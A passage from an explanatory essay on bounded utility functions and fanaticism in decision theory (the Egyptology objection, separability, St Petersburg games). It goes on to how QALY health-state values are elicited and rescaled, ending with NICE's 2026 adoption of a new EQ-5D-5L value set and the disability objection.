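If no one has lived before, the person should gamble rather than save one life for certain only when the chance of success is above about 1 in 10 billion. If 100 billion people have already lived happy lives, that threshold is about 1 in 110 billion. At odds of 1 in 50 billion, the person should therefore save the life in the first case and gamble in the second, even though the options and the people they affect are the same.

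New evidence about the past can then reverse a decision. At odds of 1 in 112 billion, someone who believes in 100 billion past lives should save the certain life. If archaeologists find that another three billion people lived happily long ago, the threshold for gambling drops to 1 in 113 billion, and the person should gamble instead.

A populous past makes the person more willing to gamble because it reduces the value of one more life faster than it reduces the distance to the ceiling. With a populous enough past, the threshold falls so low that any odds become acceptable. Tarsney (2024) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that nobody can reject all such gambles while holding three plausible principles: that preferences don't go in circles, that a minimal form of dominance holds, and that for any outcome, a better and a worse one are possible. Since u never reaches 1, every outcome can be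 improved, and so a person with this utility function accepts some extremely long shots.

Defenders of bounds can reply that the past hardly matters at ordinary stakes. Suppose the gamble would save a million people instead of an unlimited number. Saving one life for certain is then better than the gamble if the odds of winning are below about 1.0001 in a million with an empty past, or about 1.00001 in a million after 100 billion lives. Such a small difference would change hardly any real decisions. But the bound also makes little difference at these stakes, and when the stakes are vast enough for it to help, past lives, such as those in ancient Egypt, also affect which option is better.

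Another reply is to choose a different bounded function:

v(n) = 1 − e^(−n/K)

Each new life now closes the same fraction of the remaining distance to 1, so the threshold stays at about 1 in 10 billion however many people have lived. Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, discusses a function of this kind and shows that it fails if lives can be bad as well as good, because we then have to extend it to negative numbers, where it falls without limit.

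For example, suppose each miserable life counts as −1. A trillion miserable lives then have a utility of about −2.7 × 10⁴³, while no number of happy lives has a utility above 1. Someone who uses v would therefore prefer an empty world to a perfect one with a 1 in 10⁴³ risk of a trillion miserable lives. This is fanaticism about losses, which the function brings back even though it avoids fanaticism about gains.

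Russell proves that this doesn't depend on the particular formula. Suppose known facts about distant places never affect our choices, good and bad things elsewhere can always offset what happens here, and we accept some widely used principles about risk. Then we have to be fanatical about gains, losses or both, unless some simple coin tosses between a good and a bad outcome are not good, bad or neutral.

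### Uncertainty about other places

Beckstead and Thomas argue that timid people must also let events in distant galaxies affect their choices. Suppose we are choosing between two plans, while people in a galaxy we can't affect face their own gamble.

| | Heads (50%) | Tails, and a rare draw wins (0.01%) | Anything else (49.99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | 10²⁰ lives | 0 | 0 |
| Second plan | 0 | 10¹⁴ lives | 0 |
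| Other galaxy, whatever we do | 10¹⁴ lives | 0 | 0 |

The first plan offers a million times as many lives with 5,000 times the probability. Without the other galaxy, the first plan has an expected utility of 0.5 on the scale of u, and the second has 0.0001. But when we include the other galaxy, the second plan has the higher expected utility, about 0.50005 compared with 0.50000. If the coin lands heads, the other galaxy already brings the total close to the ceiling, so our 10²⁰ lives add almost nothing.

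Separability is the principle that if two options leave everything elsewhere the same, what happens elsewhere shouldn't affect which is better. The first plan is clearly better taken alone, so separability implies that it is still better when we include the other galaxy. That means preferring a slightly smaller chance of far more lives, as in the devil's offer. Repeating the argument leads to fanaticism.

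Kosonen presents a related argument by Russell that doesn't depend on any particular utility function. It relies on stochastic dominance, which says that one gamble is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. A small example shows how it works:

| | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky option | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
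| Lives elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Safe option plus elsewhere | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Risky option plus elsewhere | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Either option leads to a total of one, two, three or four lives. The safe option has a 40% chance of one and a 20% chance of four, while the risky option has a 20% chance of one and a 40% chance of four. The chances of two and of three are the same for both, so the risky option is better overall. If what happens elsewhere shouldn't matter, the risky option is also better on its own. The same construction works for any probability, however small, given enough possible outcomes elsewhere.

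In this example, the lives elsewhere depend on the same event as the risky option, but Wilkinson's version doesn't need this link. He supposes that we are uncertain how much value the Bronze Age Indus Valley civilisation had, and that the possible values are spread very widely. A risky option can then be better than a safe one once we include this uncertainty, even if it is no better when the two are compared alone.

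Suppose years of research would reveal exactly what happened there. If known facts about the past shouldn't affect our choices, someone who rejects fanaticism will find the risky option no better whatever the research reveals. Until then, stochastic dominance requires them to prefer the risky option. They know the research would change their mind whatever it revealed, but they can't act on that knowledge until they do the research. Wilkinson considers this implication more absurd than fanaticism and calls the argument the Indology objection.

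Someone who uses u avoids this inconsistency, because some discoveries about the Indus Valley would make the gamble better. But they again face the Egyptology objection, in which known facts about the distant past change what to do now. Wilkinson thinks that is even worse than being sensitive to uncertainty about the past.

### What fanaticism costs

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism to avoid these results. In a case he calls Dyson's Wager, $2,000 could either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research into running minds on an exotic form of matter in the far future. Even if the research had a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of creating infinitely many happy lives, he would call funding it the better choice. He argues that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor evidence against this conclusion, since people often treat a 1% risk as no risk at all.

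Beckstead and Thomas think fanatics are committed to more than they may intend. Fanatics hold that, for any certain finite gain, a tiny chance of a large enough finite gain is better. The same chance of an infinite gain must then be better too. Fanatics must therefore prefer any chance above zero of an infinite gain, however small, to every finite good.

The principles that seemed to support fanaticism also create problems for it. Russell, adapting earlier proofs, shows this for separability with three St Petersburg games. Game W pays 2, 4, 8 lives and so on. Games X and Y have the same odds but pay one life fewer for each outcome, so W is better than either. By separability, playing W both here and in a distant galaxy is better than playing X here and Y there.

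But we can link the games with an extra coin. If it lands heads, X pays 1 and Y pays twice W's prize minus 1, and if it lands tails, the two switch. Each game still has the right odds when we look at it alone. Together, X and Y always pay

1 + (2W − 1) = 2W

which is exactly what two copies of W pay. The two copies can't be both better than X and Y and equally good. Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance, and thinks that only the number of happy lives matters, must therefore give up separability as a general rule.

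Fanatics can limit separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes, which avoids the contradiction and still supports their view. Russell asks why we should trust the limited rule, since the idea behind it, that events we can't affect are irrelevant, supports the general rule equally well. Kosonen mentions the option of applying separability only when the gambles elsewhere are independent of ours, which rules out the linked games and still leads to fanaticism. Wilkinson defends his argument against Russell's objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2023).

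The Indology objection has a similar weakness. It assumes a principle Russell calls reflection: if one option would be no better than another whatever we learned, it is no better now. But fanatics violate this principle themselves. Suppose a fanatic owns a St Petersburg game that pays 3, 5, 9 lives and so on. It is better than the usual game, which pays 2, 4, 8 and so on, because it pays one more life for each outcome. Once the coin has landed, the prize is finite, and the fanatic would rather swap it for a fresh play of the usual game. They know they will want to swap whatever the prize is, yet they prefer the improved game now.

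A trader could exploit this. In Kosonen's example, the fanatic knows that after seeing the prize they will pay $100 to swap it for the usual game, so they pay $50 in advance to prevent the swap. They could have kept the improved game for free by declining every offer.

Russell concludes that every consistent view is strange and doesn't choose between them. If we accept stochastic dominance, the main possibilities are:

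| View | Accepts any odds for a large enough gain | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on value | Yes | Separability as a general rule, and reflection |
| One limit on total value, as with u | No | Separability, even when we know what happens elsewhere |
| Separate limits on value here and elsewhere | No | The idea that enough gains elsewhere can make up for any loss here |
| Many gambles are incomparable | It is neither better nor worse to accept | Separability, and many comparisons |

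Separate limits for different times and places avoid the Egyptology objection, because past lives no longer reduce how much value can be added here. But if a distant galaxy already has enough happy people, its value is so close to its limit that no number of additional happy lives there could compensate for a disaster here, even if distance makes no other moral difference.

Someone who is unsure which view is right may be unable to stay neutral. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if we handle uncertainty about values by maximising expected utility, giving fanaticism any nonzero probability makes us fanatical. As with the near-absolutist theory about lying, the view that assigns the largest values determines our choices. The bound then prevents fanaticism only for people who are certain that utility is bounded or who limit each theory's influence separately.

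### Bounded people and an unbounded total

A limit seems more plausible when someone is choosing only for themselves. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a longer life could offer a person only so much. Beckstead and Thomas doubt this, and they find limits even less plausible for other goods. Someone might be content with a thousand happy years and refuse to risk them for a million. It is much harder to say that saving the billionth stranger matters less than saving the first, since each has just as much to lose. Wilkinson built Dyson's Wager around many separate lives so that a limit on the value of one life wouldn't settle the case.

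*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* defends a limit in both cases by appealing to introspection. When its author imagines better and better utopias, further improvements seem to matter less and less, whether they add happy people or make one person happier. This is useful evidence about one person's values, but others may imagine the same utopias and feel no such limit. The argument is also less convincing for suffering because, as Beckstead and Thomas point out, further years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad.

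These views suggest a compromise that limits the value of each person's life, but not the number of lives that can count. Relative utilitarianism does this by giving each person a utility between 0 and 1 and adding these up. With a fixed population of eight billion, the total can't go above eight billion. But if the population can grow without limit, so can the total. For example, 10¹⁰⁰ people with a utility of 1 each would give a total of 10¹⁰⁰.

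The mugger can therefore promise to create an enormous number of happy people, none with a utility above 1, instead of promising Pascal endless days of bliss. The common limit caps how much a single utility monster can add to total utility, but not how much a crowd of ordinary people can add. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* quotes a reader of one of its author's earlier posts who noticed that, conversely, a limit on the value of additional people doesn't stop a mugger who promises vast utility to just one person.

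We could limit the total by giving people smaller and smaller weights. Russell describes a model in which each person's welfare lies between 0 and 1 and the people in a galaxy have a fixed order. If the first person counts for 1/2, the second for 1/4, the third for 1/8 and so on, the total never goes above 1. But the fortieth person's whole life counts for less than a trillionth, and someone has to choose the order, so this abandons the equal treatment that the common limits were meant to provide.

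Taking the average keeps everyone's weight equal and always gives a number between 0 and 1. However, it faces the original Egyptology objection, because whether a new life improves the world depends on how well off people were thousands of years ago. Adding a person with a utility of 0.6 raises the average if everyone else has averaged 0.5, but lowers it if they have averaged 0.7.

We could also add everyone's utilities to get a total T, and use T/(T + K) as society's utility, where K is a positive constant. This treats people alike and never goes above 1, but it can overrule a unanimous preference. Suppose 100 billion people can either each get a utility of 0.5 for certain or share one coin toss that gives everyone 1 for heads and 0.02 for tails. The toss has an expected utility of 0.51 for each person, so everyone prefers it. But if K is 10 billion, society's expected utility is 0.83 for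 the certain option and only 0.54 for the toss, so society rejects it.

Harsanyi's theorem implies that adjusting the formula won't help, because only a weighted sum of individual utilities avoids such conflicts. With equal weights, that sum grows with the number of people.

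## Health-state values: a bounded scale in public use

Health services already add up values across people using a bounded scale. They measure health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, where a year in full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0. Five extra years in a state worth 0.6 add 3 QALYs, as does raising someone from 0.6 to 0.9 for ten years. NICE, which advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments are worth their cost, now uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY gained.

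This only makes sense if we can compare one person's preferences about health with another's, which *Social tariffs and democratic choice* lists among the strong assumptions behind the QALY. In practice, the comparison depends on how researchers arrive at numbers like 0.6.

### Trading years for health

The EQ-5D is a short questionnaire on which patients describe their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version has three levels of severity for each, which makes 243 possible health states, and a newer version has five levels and 3,125 states. In Britain, the judgement of how bad a state is overall comes from interviews with members of the public, not from the patients.

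The usual interview method is the time trade-off. An interviewer asks someone to imagine ten years with certain health problems, followed by death, and then offers a shorter life in full health instead. The interviewer varies the length of the healthy life until the person can't choose between the two. If that happens at x healthy years, the state's value is

x / 10

Someone who finds six healthy years as good as ten years in a given health state values that state at 0.6. The method works like the earlier gamble between Paris and the village, with years of life in place of probabilities. It assumes that people would give up the same proportion of their life however long it is.

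Dolan, Gudex and colleagues collected answers from 3,395 people for the first British study, reported in *The time trade-off method*. They couldn't ask about all 243 states, so in *Modelling valuations for health states* Dolan estimated most of the values from the states that people had judged directly. The complete list, called a value set, gives the same value to two patients who tick the same boxes, even if one minds the condition far more.

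### States worse than dead

Some people would rather die at once than spend ten years in a very bad state. They would give up all ten healthy years to avoid it, so the formula can't give the state a low enough value. *Time trade-off* describes how the British interviewers therefore began with a sorting question, which asked whether people would prefer immediate death or ten years in the state.

Anyone who chose death then faced a different trade. They could die now, or spend 10 − x years in the state followed by x years in full health. If they were indifferent, the bad years and the good years had to cancel out:

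(10 − x) × value + x = 0

which gives

value = −x / (10 − x)

*A uniform Time Trade Off method* (Devlin, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of someone who is indifferent between dying now and living six years in a health state followed by four healthy years. The state's value is then −4/6, or about −0.67.

The interviewers changed x in steps of three months. The most extreme answer they could record was that nine years and nine months of full health were needed to make up for three months in the state, which gives a value of −9.75/0.25 = −39. Tilling, Devlin and Tsuchiya (2008), in *Protocols for TTO Valuations of Health States Worse than Dead*, point out that this floor depends on the size of the steps. It would have been −9 with steps of one year and −119 with steps of one month. A person who wouldn't accept any time in the state would have a value of minus infinity.

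Researchers average these answers, so one person at −39 cancels out 39 people who think the state is as good as full health. That person has the influence of a utility monster, and much of that influence comes from the researchers' choice of three-month steps.

Researchers dealt with this by rescaling the negative answers so that none fell below −1. If v is the original negative value, the British rescaling is

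v / (1 − v)

The answer of −0.67 becomes −0.67/1.67 = −0.40, and −39 becomes −0.975. Substituting the interview formula into this one gives −x/10. The American researchers instead divided each negative answer by 39. Lamers (2007), in *The transformation of utilities for health states worse than death*, also tested a third method, which raises every answer below −1 to −1 and leaves the others unchanged.

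| Healthy years demanded (x) | Original value | British rescaling | American rescaling | Cut off at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.67 | −0.40 | −0.02 | −0.67 |
| 8 | −4 | −0.80 | −0.10 | −1 |
| 9.75 | −39 | −0.975 | −1 | −1 |

Lamers compared the three methods using answers from 298 Dutch respondents and concluded that the choice among them is arbitrary and changes the value set.

### How much depends on the rescaling

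The effect on average values is large. Augestad, Rand-Hendriksen and colleagues (2009), in *Choice of Transformation of Negative Utilities*, used the raw British and American answers to calculate the average difference in value between every possible pair of the 243 states. For the British answers, it was 0.345 with the British rescaling and 0.255 with the American one, which is close to the published American figure of 0.246. Most of the apparent difference between British and American attitudes to illness therefore came from how researchers had rescaled the negative answers.

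Bansback, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2012) found something similar in *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States*. Switching from the British to the American method changed the values of 159 of the 243 health states by more than 0.05, and 79 by more than 0.1. They warn that policymakers could reach opposite conclusions depending on the method, but they didn't rework any actual decisions.

Rescaling can change how two treatments rank. Suppose everyone gives the answer in the table's first row. One treatment moves patients from that state to one as bad as being dead, and another moves patients from 0.5 to full health. On the original values, the first treatment gains 0.67 QALYs a year and the second gains 0.5. The British rescaling reduces the first treatment's gain to 0.40, which is less than the second's, and the American rescaling reduces it to almost nothing.

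Devlin and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the rescaled negative numbers are no longer on the same scale as the positive ones. For a single respondent, the British rescaling turns a rise from −4 to −1.5 into a rise from −0.8 to −0.6. A QALY calculation then counts the original gain of 2.5 as 0.2, the same as a rise from 0.6 to 0.8.

They also see no theoretical reason why a state can't be worse than −1. In QALY terms, living to 50 in full health and then dying is exactly as good as living to 52 in full health and then spending one more year at −2. This wouldn't seem odd to people who think a year of torture could cancel out two good years. Tilling and colleagues report that Richardson and Hawthorne proposed a higher floor of −0.25 in 2001, because they didn't believe anyone could experience a state as bad as −1.

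Most researchers had in effect chosen a floor of 0 without discussing it. Of the 369 time trade-off studies that Tilling and colleagues reviewed, 333 assumed that every state was better than being dead.

### Building the limit into the interview

The EuroQol Group, which develops the EQ-5D, settled on a new interview in 2012 that can't produce a value below −1. Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013), in *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, tested it on 121 people in Rotterdam. It starts with the ordinary trade. If someone gives up all ten healthy years, the interviewer offers a new choice between x years in full health and a longer life, with ten years in full health followed by ten in the bad state. The value is then

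(x − 10) / 10

Someone who is indifferent at seven healthy years gives the state a value of −0.3. If they would rather die now than live the longer life, they have given up all the years on offer, and the state gets −1.

These answers don't need rescaling afterwards, which is an improvement, but the floor still depends on the lengths of time chosen for the interview. It is −1 because the interview sets ten healthy years against ten bad ones. An earlier trial in four countries used ten healthy years and five bad ones, which put the floor at −2, and nine people (11%) gave one very severe state a value below −1. The new interview would have recorded all nine values as −1. Janssen and colleagues also report that people gave up more time when interviewers offered more, so the limit may influence people's answers as well as truncating some of them.

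An answer of −1 could come from someone who values the state at exactly −1 or from someone who would have gone much lower. *New methods for modelling EQ‐5D‐5L value sets* therefore treats it as "−1 or lower" and estimates the missing part statistically. This stops the limit from pulling the averages up, but the estimate depends on assumptions about answers that nobody gave. The limit also hides differences between bad states. If someone puts two states at −1 but thinks one is far worse, a treatment that moves a patient from the worse state to the better one gains nothing according to that person's answers.

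*Valuation of Health States Considered to Be Worse Than Death* examined how closely the new interview's values track the severity of the health states. In Singapore, where about a third of the values were negative, the correlation with severity was −0.614 for positive values and −0.016 for negative ones. The average negative value rose slightly as the states got worse, from −0.98 to −0.89, possibly because only people with very strong feelings call a mild state worse than dead. Four other countries gave similar results. Negative values from the interview therefore seem to show that people would rather be dead, but very little about how strong that preference is.

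Limits of −1 and 1 don't give everyone equal influence either. Zero on this scale is being dead, and many people rate some health states below that. Suppose Ewa gives the worst health state −1, while Jan gives it 0.5. Full health is 1, so it is 2 units above the worst state for Ewa and half a unit above it for Jan.

| | Loss from severe pain | Loss from being unable to walk | Loss in the worst state |
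|---|---|---|---|
| Ewa | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Jan | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.40 | |
| Average after dividing by each person's largest loss | 0.30 | 0.50 | |

Pain is worse than being unable to walk by the ordinary average. *What if 0 is not equal to 0?* proposes dividing each person's losses by their largest one, which is zero-one scaling applied to health states. This method reverses the ranking.

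Zero-one scaling isn't clearly fairer here. The ordinary method treats a healthy year as worth the same to everyone, so it uses a shared unit of the kind Caradonna and Raines describe. Ewa has more influence than Jan because she would give up more of her life to avoid illness. That difference is relevant to deciding how to trade length of life against quality of life. But her influence still stops growing at −1, a limit set only by the length of the lives in the interview.

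### Patients or the public

A value set also depends on whom the researchers interview. NICE asks for values from a representative sample of the UK population. The usual argument for asking the public is that they pay for the health service and any of them might need it. The argument for asking patients is that they know what the condition is like. People who live with a disability often rate their lives higher than others imagine, partly because they have adapted.

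Using patients' values wouldn't always help patients. Suppose the public puts life with some condition at 0.5 and patients put it at 0.8:

| | Public's value (0.5) | Patients' value (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a patient alive for a year | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Curing the condition for a year | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The patients' higher value makes it more worthwhile to keep them alive and less worthwhile to cure them. Someone could defend either column, but a patient who wants both treatments does better under the patients' values for the one that keeps them alive and under the other column for the cure.

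Values also vary between countries. Bansback and colleagues found that Canadians rated severe states higher than the British had, and the two value sets differed by 0.169 on average, although both teams used the same rescaling. It is hard to know how much of the difference reflects national attitudes. The British answered in person and the Canadians online, and the Canadian team left out 888 of the 2,033 people who finished the survey because they seemed not to have understood it or to have lost interest.

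One ground for exclusion was rating at least four of the five states as worse than dead. Some of these respondents may have meant it, in which case the rule removed exactly the people whose answers the floor at −1 was supposed to limit. Including everyone would have lowered the value of having moderate trouble walking, with no other problems, from 0.843 to 0.493, so the choice of whose answers to keep mattered even more than the choice of rescaling.

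### Why NICE changed its values in 2026

Until 2026, NICE used the values from the British interviews of the early 1990s. Researchers published a newer set for England in 2018, in which the worst state had a value of −0.285 instead of −0.594. After independent reviewers raised concerns about the data and the modelling, NICE declined to use the newer set and asked for a new study with stricter checks.

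For that study, *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults in 2023, using the method with −1 built in. NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the results, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), an article for the drug industry's trade association. NICE's consultation document from April, *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), gives three reasons: the population and its attitudes have changed since the 1990s, the five-level questionnaire picks up smaller differences in health, and interview methods have improved. NICE planned to use the new values only for evaluations that start after the change and not to reopen old decisions just because of it.

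The worst state has hardly moved, from −0.594 to −0.567, yet the consequences are considerable. Navega Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, recalculated 39 past decisions with the new values. NICE reports these median changes:

| Type of medicine | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Other conditions, extends life | +9.6% | −8.8% |
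| Other conditions, doesn't extend life | −37.0% | +58.8% |

Patients had more QALYs under the new values in every case, with or without the new medicine. As in the example of the public and the patients, when life with an illness has a higher value, extending it usually gains more and relieving the illness often gains less. A migraine medicine that used to cost £22,000 per QALY would now cost about £35,000 if it followed the median, which moves it from below NICE's threshold range to the top of it.

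NICE cautions that the last row comes from only 11 results. Most of those medicines already had very small benefits, so a modest price cut could make up the difference, and NICE doesn't expect many patients to lose access. The trade association, whose members sell the medicines, looked at 71 appraisals and thinks some patients could lose access. There are too few decisions under the new values to tell who is right.

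### The disability objection

Disability organisations object that the QALY gives less credit for saving a disabled person's life. If Rosa uses a wheelchair and the value set puts her health at 0.7, giving her ten more years adds 7 QALYs, while doing the same for someone in full health adds 10. If there is only enough money to save one of them, maximising QALYs means letting Rosa die. The National Council on Disability, which advises the US government, made this objection in a 2019 report and called for a ban on QALYs in the country's public health programmes.

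American law already restricted the use of QALYs. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbids Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and some disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers or pays. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 bars officials negotiating drug prices from using research in a way that treats extending the life of a disabled, elderly or terminally ill person as less valuable than extending someone else's. Neither act stops private insurers or researchers from calculating QALYs.

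A defender of the QALY can rightly answer that the 0.7 describes Rosa's health, not her worth, and that the same number justifies spending money on better treatment for her. But this doesn't help her when the decision is about whose life to save.

Raising the value of life with a disability would help her in that case, but it would also make relief from the disability count for less. NICE's assessment found that people with multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy or ulcerative colitis could lose from the new values for this reason. People with cancer, whom British equality law also counts as disabled, are likely to gain. NICE intends to warn its committees about these effects and remind them that they can be flexible.

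We could avoid the conflict by counting every added year of life as 1, whatever the person's health, and valuing improvements in health separately. But then adding a year of severe pain would be as good as adding a healthy one, which many patients would dispute.

### What the common scale costs

The farmers and the town had nobody to decide which outcomes belonged on their list, but NICE does this by choosing the questionnaire and the value set. A company that wants the health service to buy its medicine has to use both in its main analysis, so it can't stretch the scale by adding a catastrophe of its own. Patients can exaggerate their symptoms, but not how much they mind them, because the questionnaire doesn't measure that.

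It also helps that everyone understands the two fixed points. *Drop Dead* (2020), a paper from the Office of Health Economics, describes them as a convention, and using death as one of them creates the negative values. But a shared convention is enough for comparing one treatment with another. NICE doesn't have to work out whose life is going better overall, which is where differences in people's capacities cause the most trouble. Even when comparing treatments, it doesn't rely on the totals alone. For the most severe conditions, it multiplies the QALYs a treatment gains by 1.2 or 1.7.

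The scale can't reflect an individual's preferences. Someone who finds migraine unbearable is given an average value based on 1,200 strangers' answers, and has no way to show that it is wrong in their case. If NICE switches to a different set of interviews, the same medicine can also become over 50% more expensive per QALY, even though its price and its effect on their headaches haven't changed.
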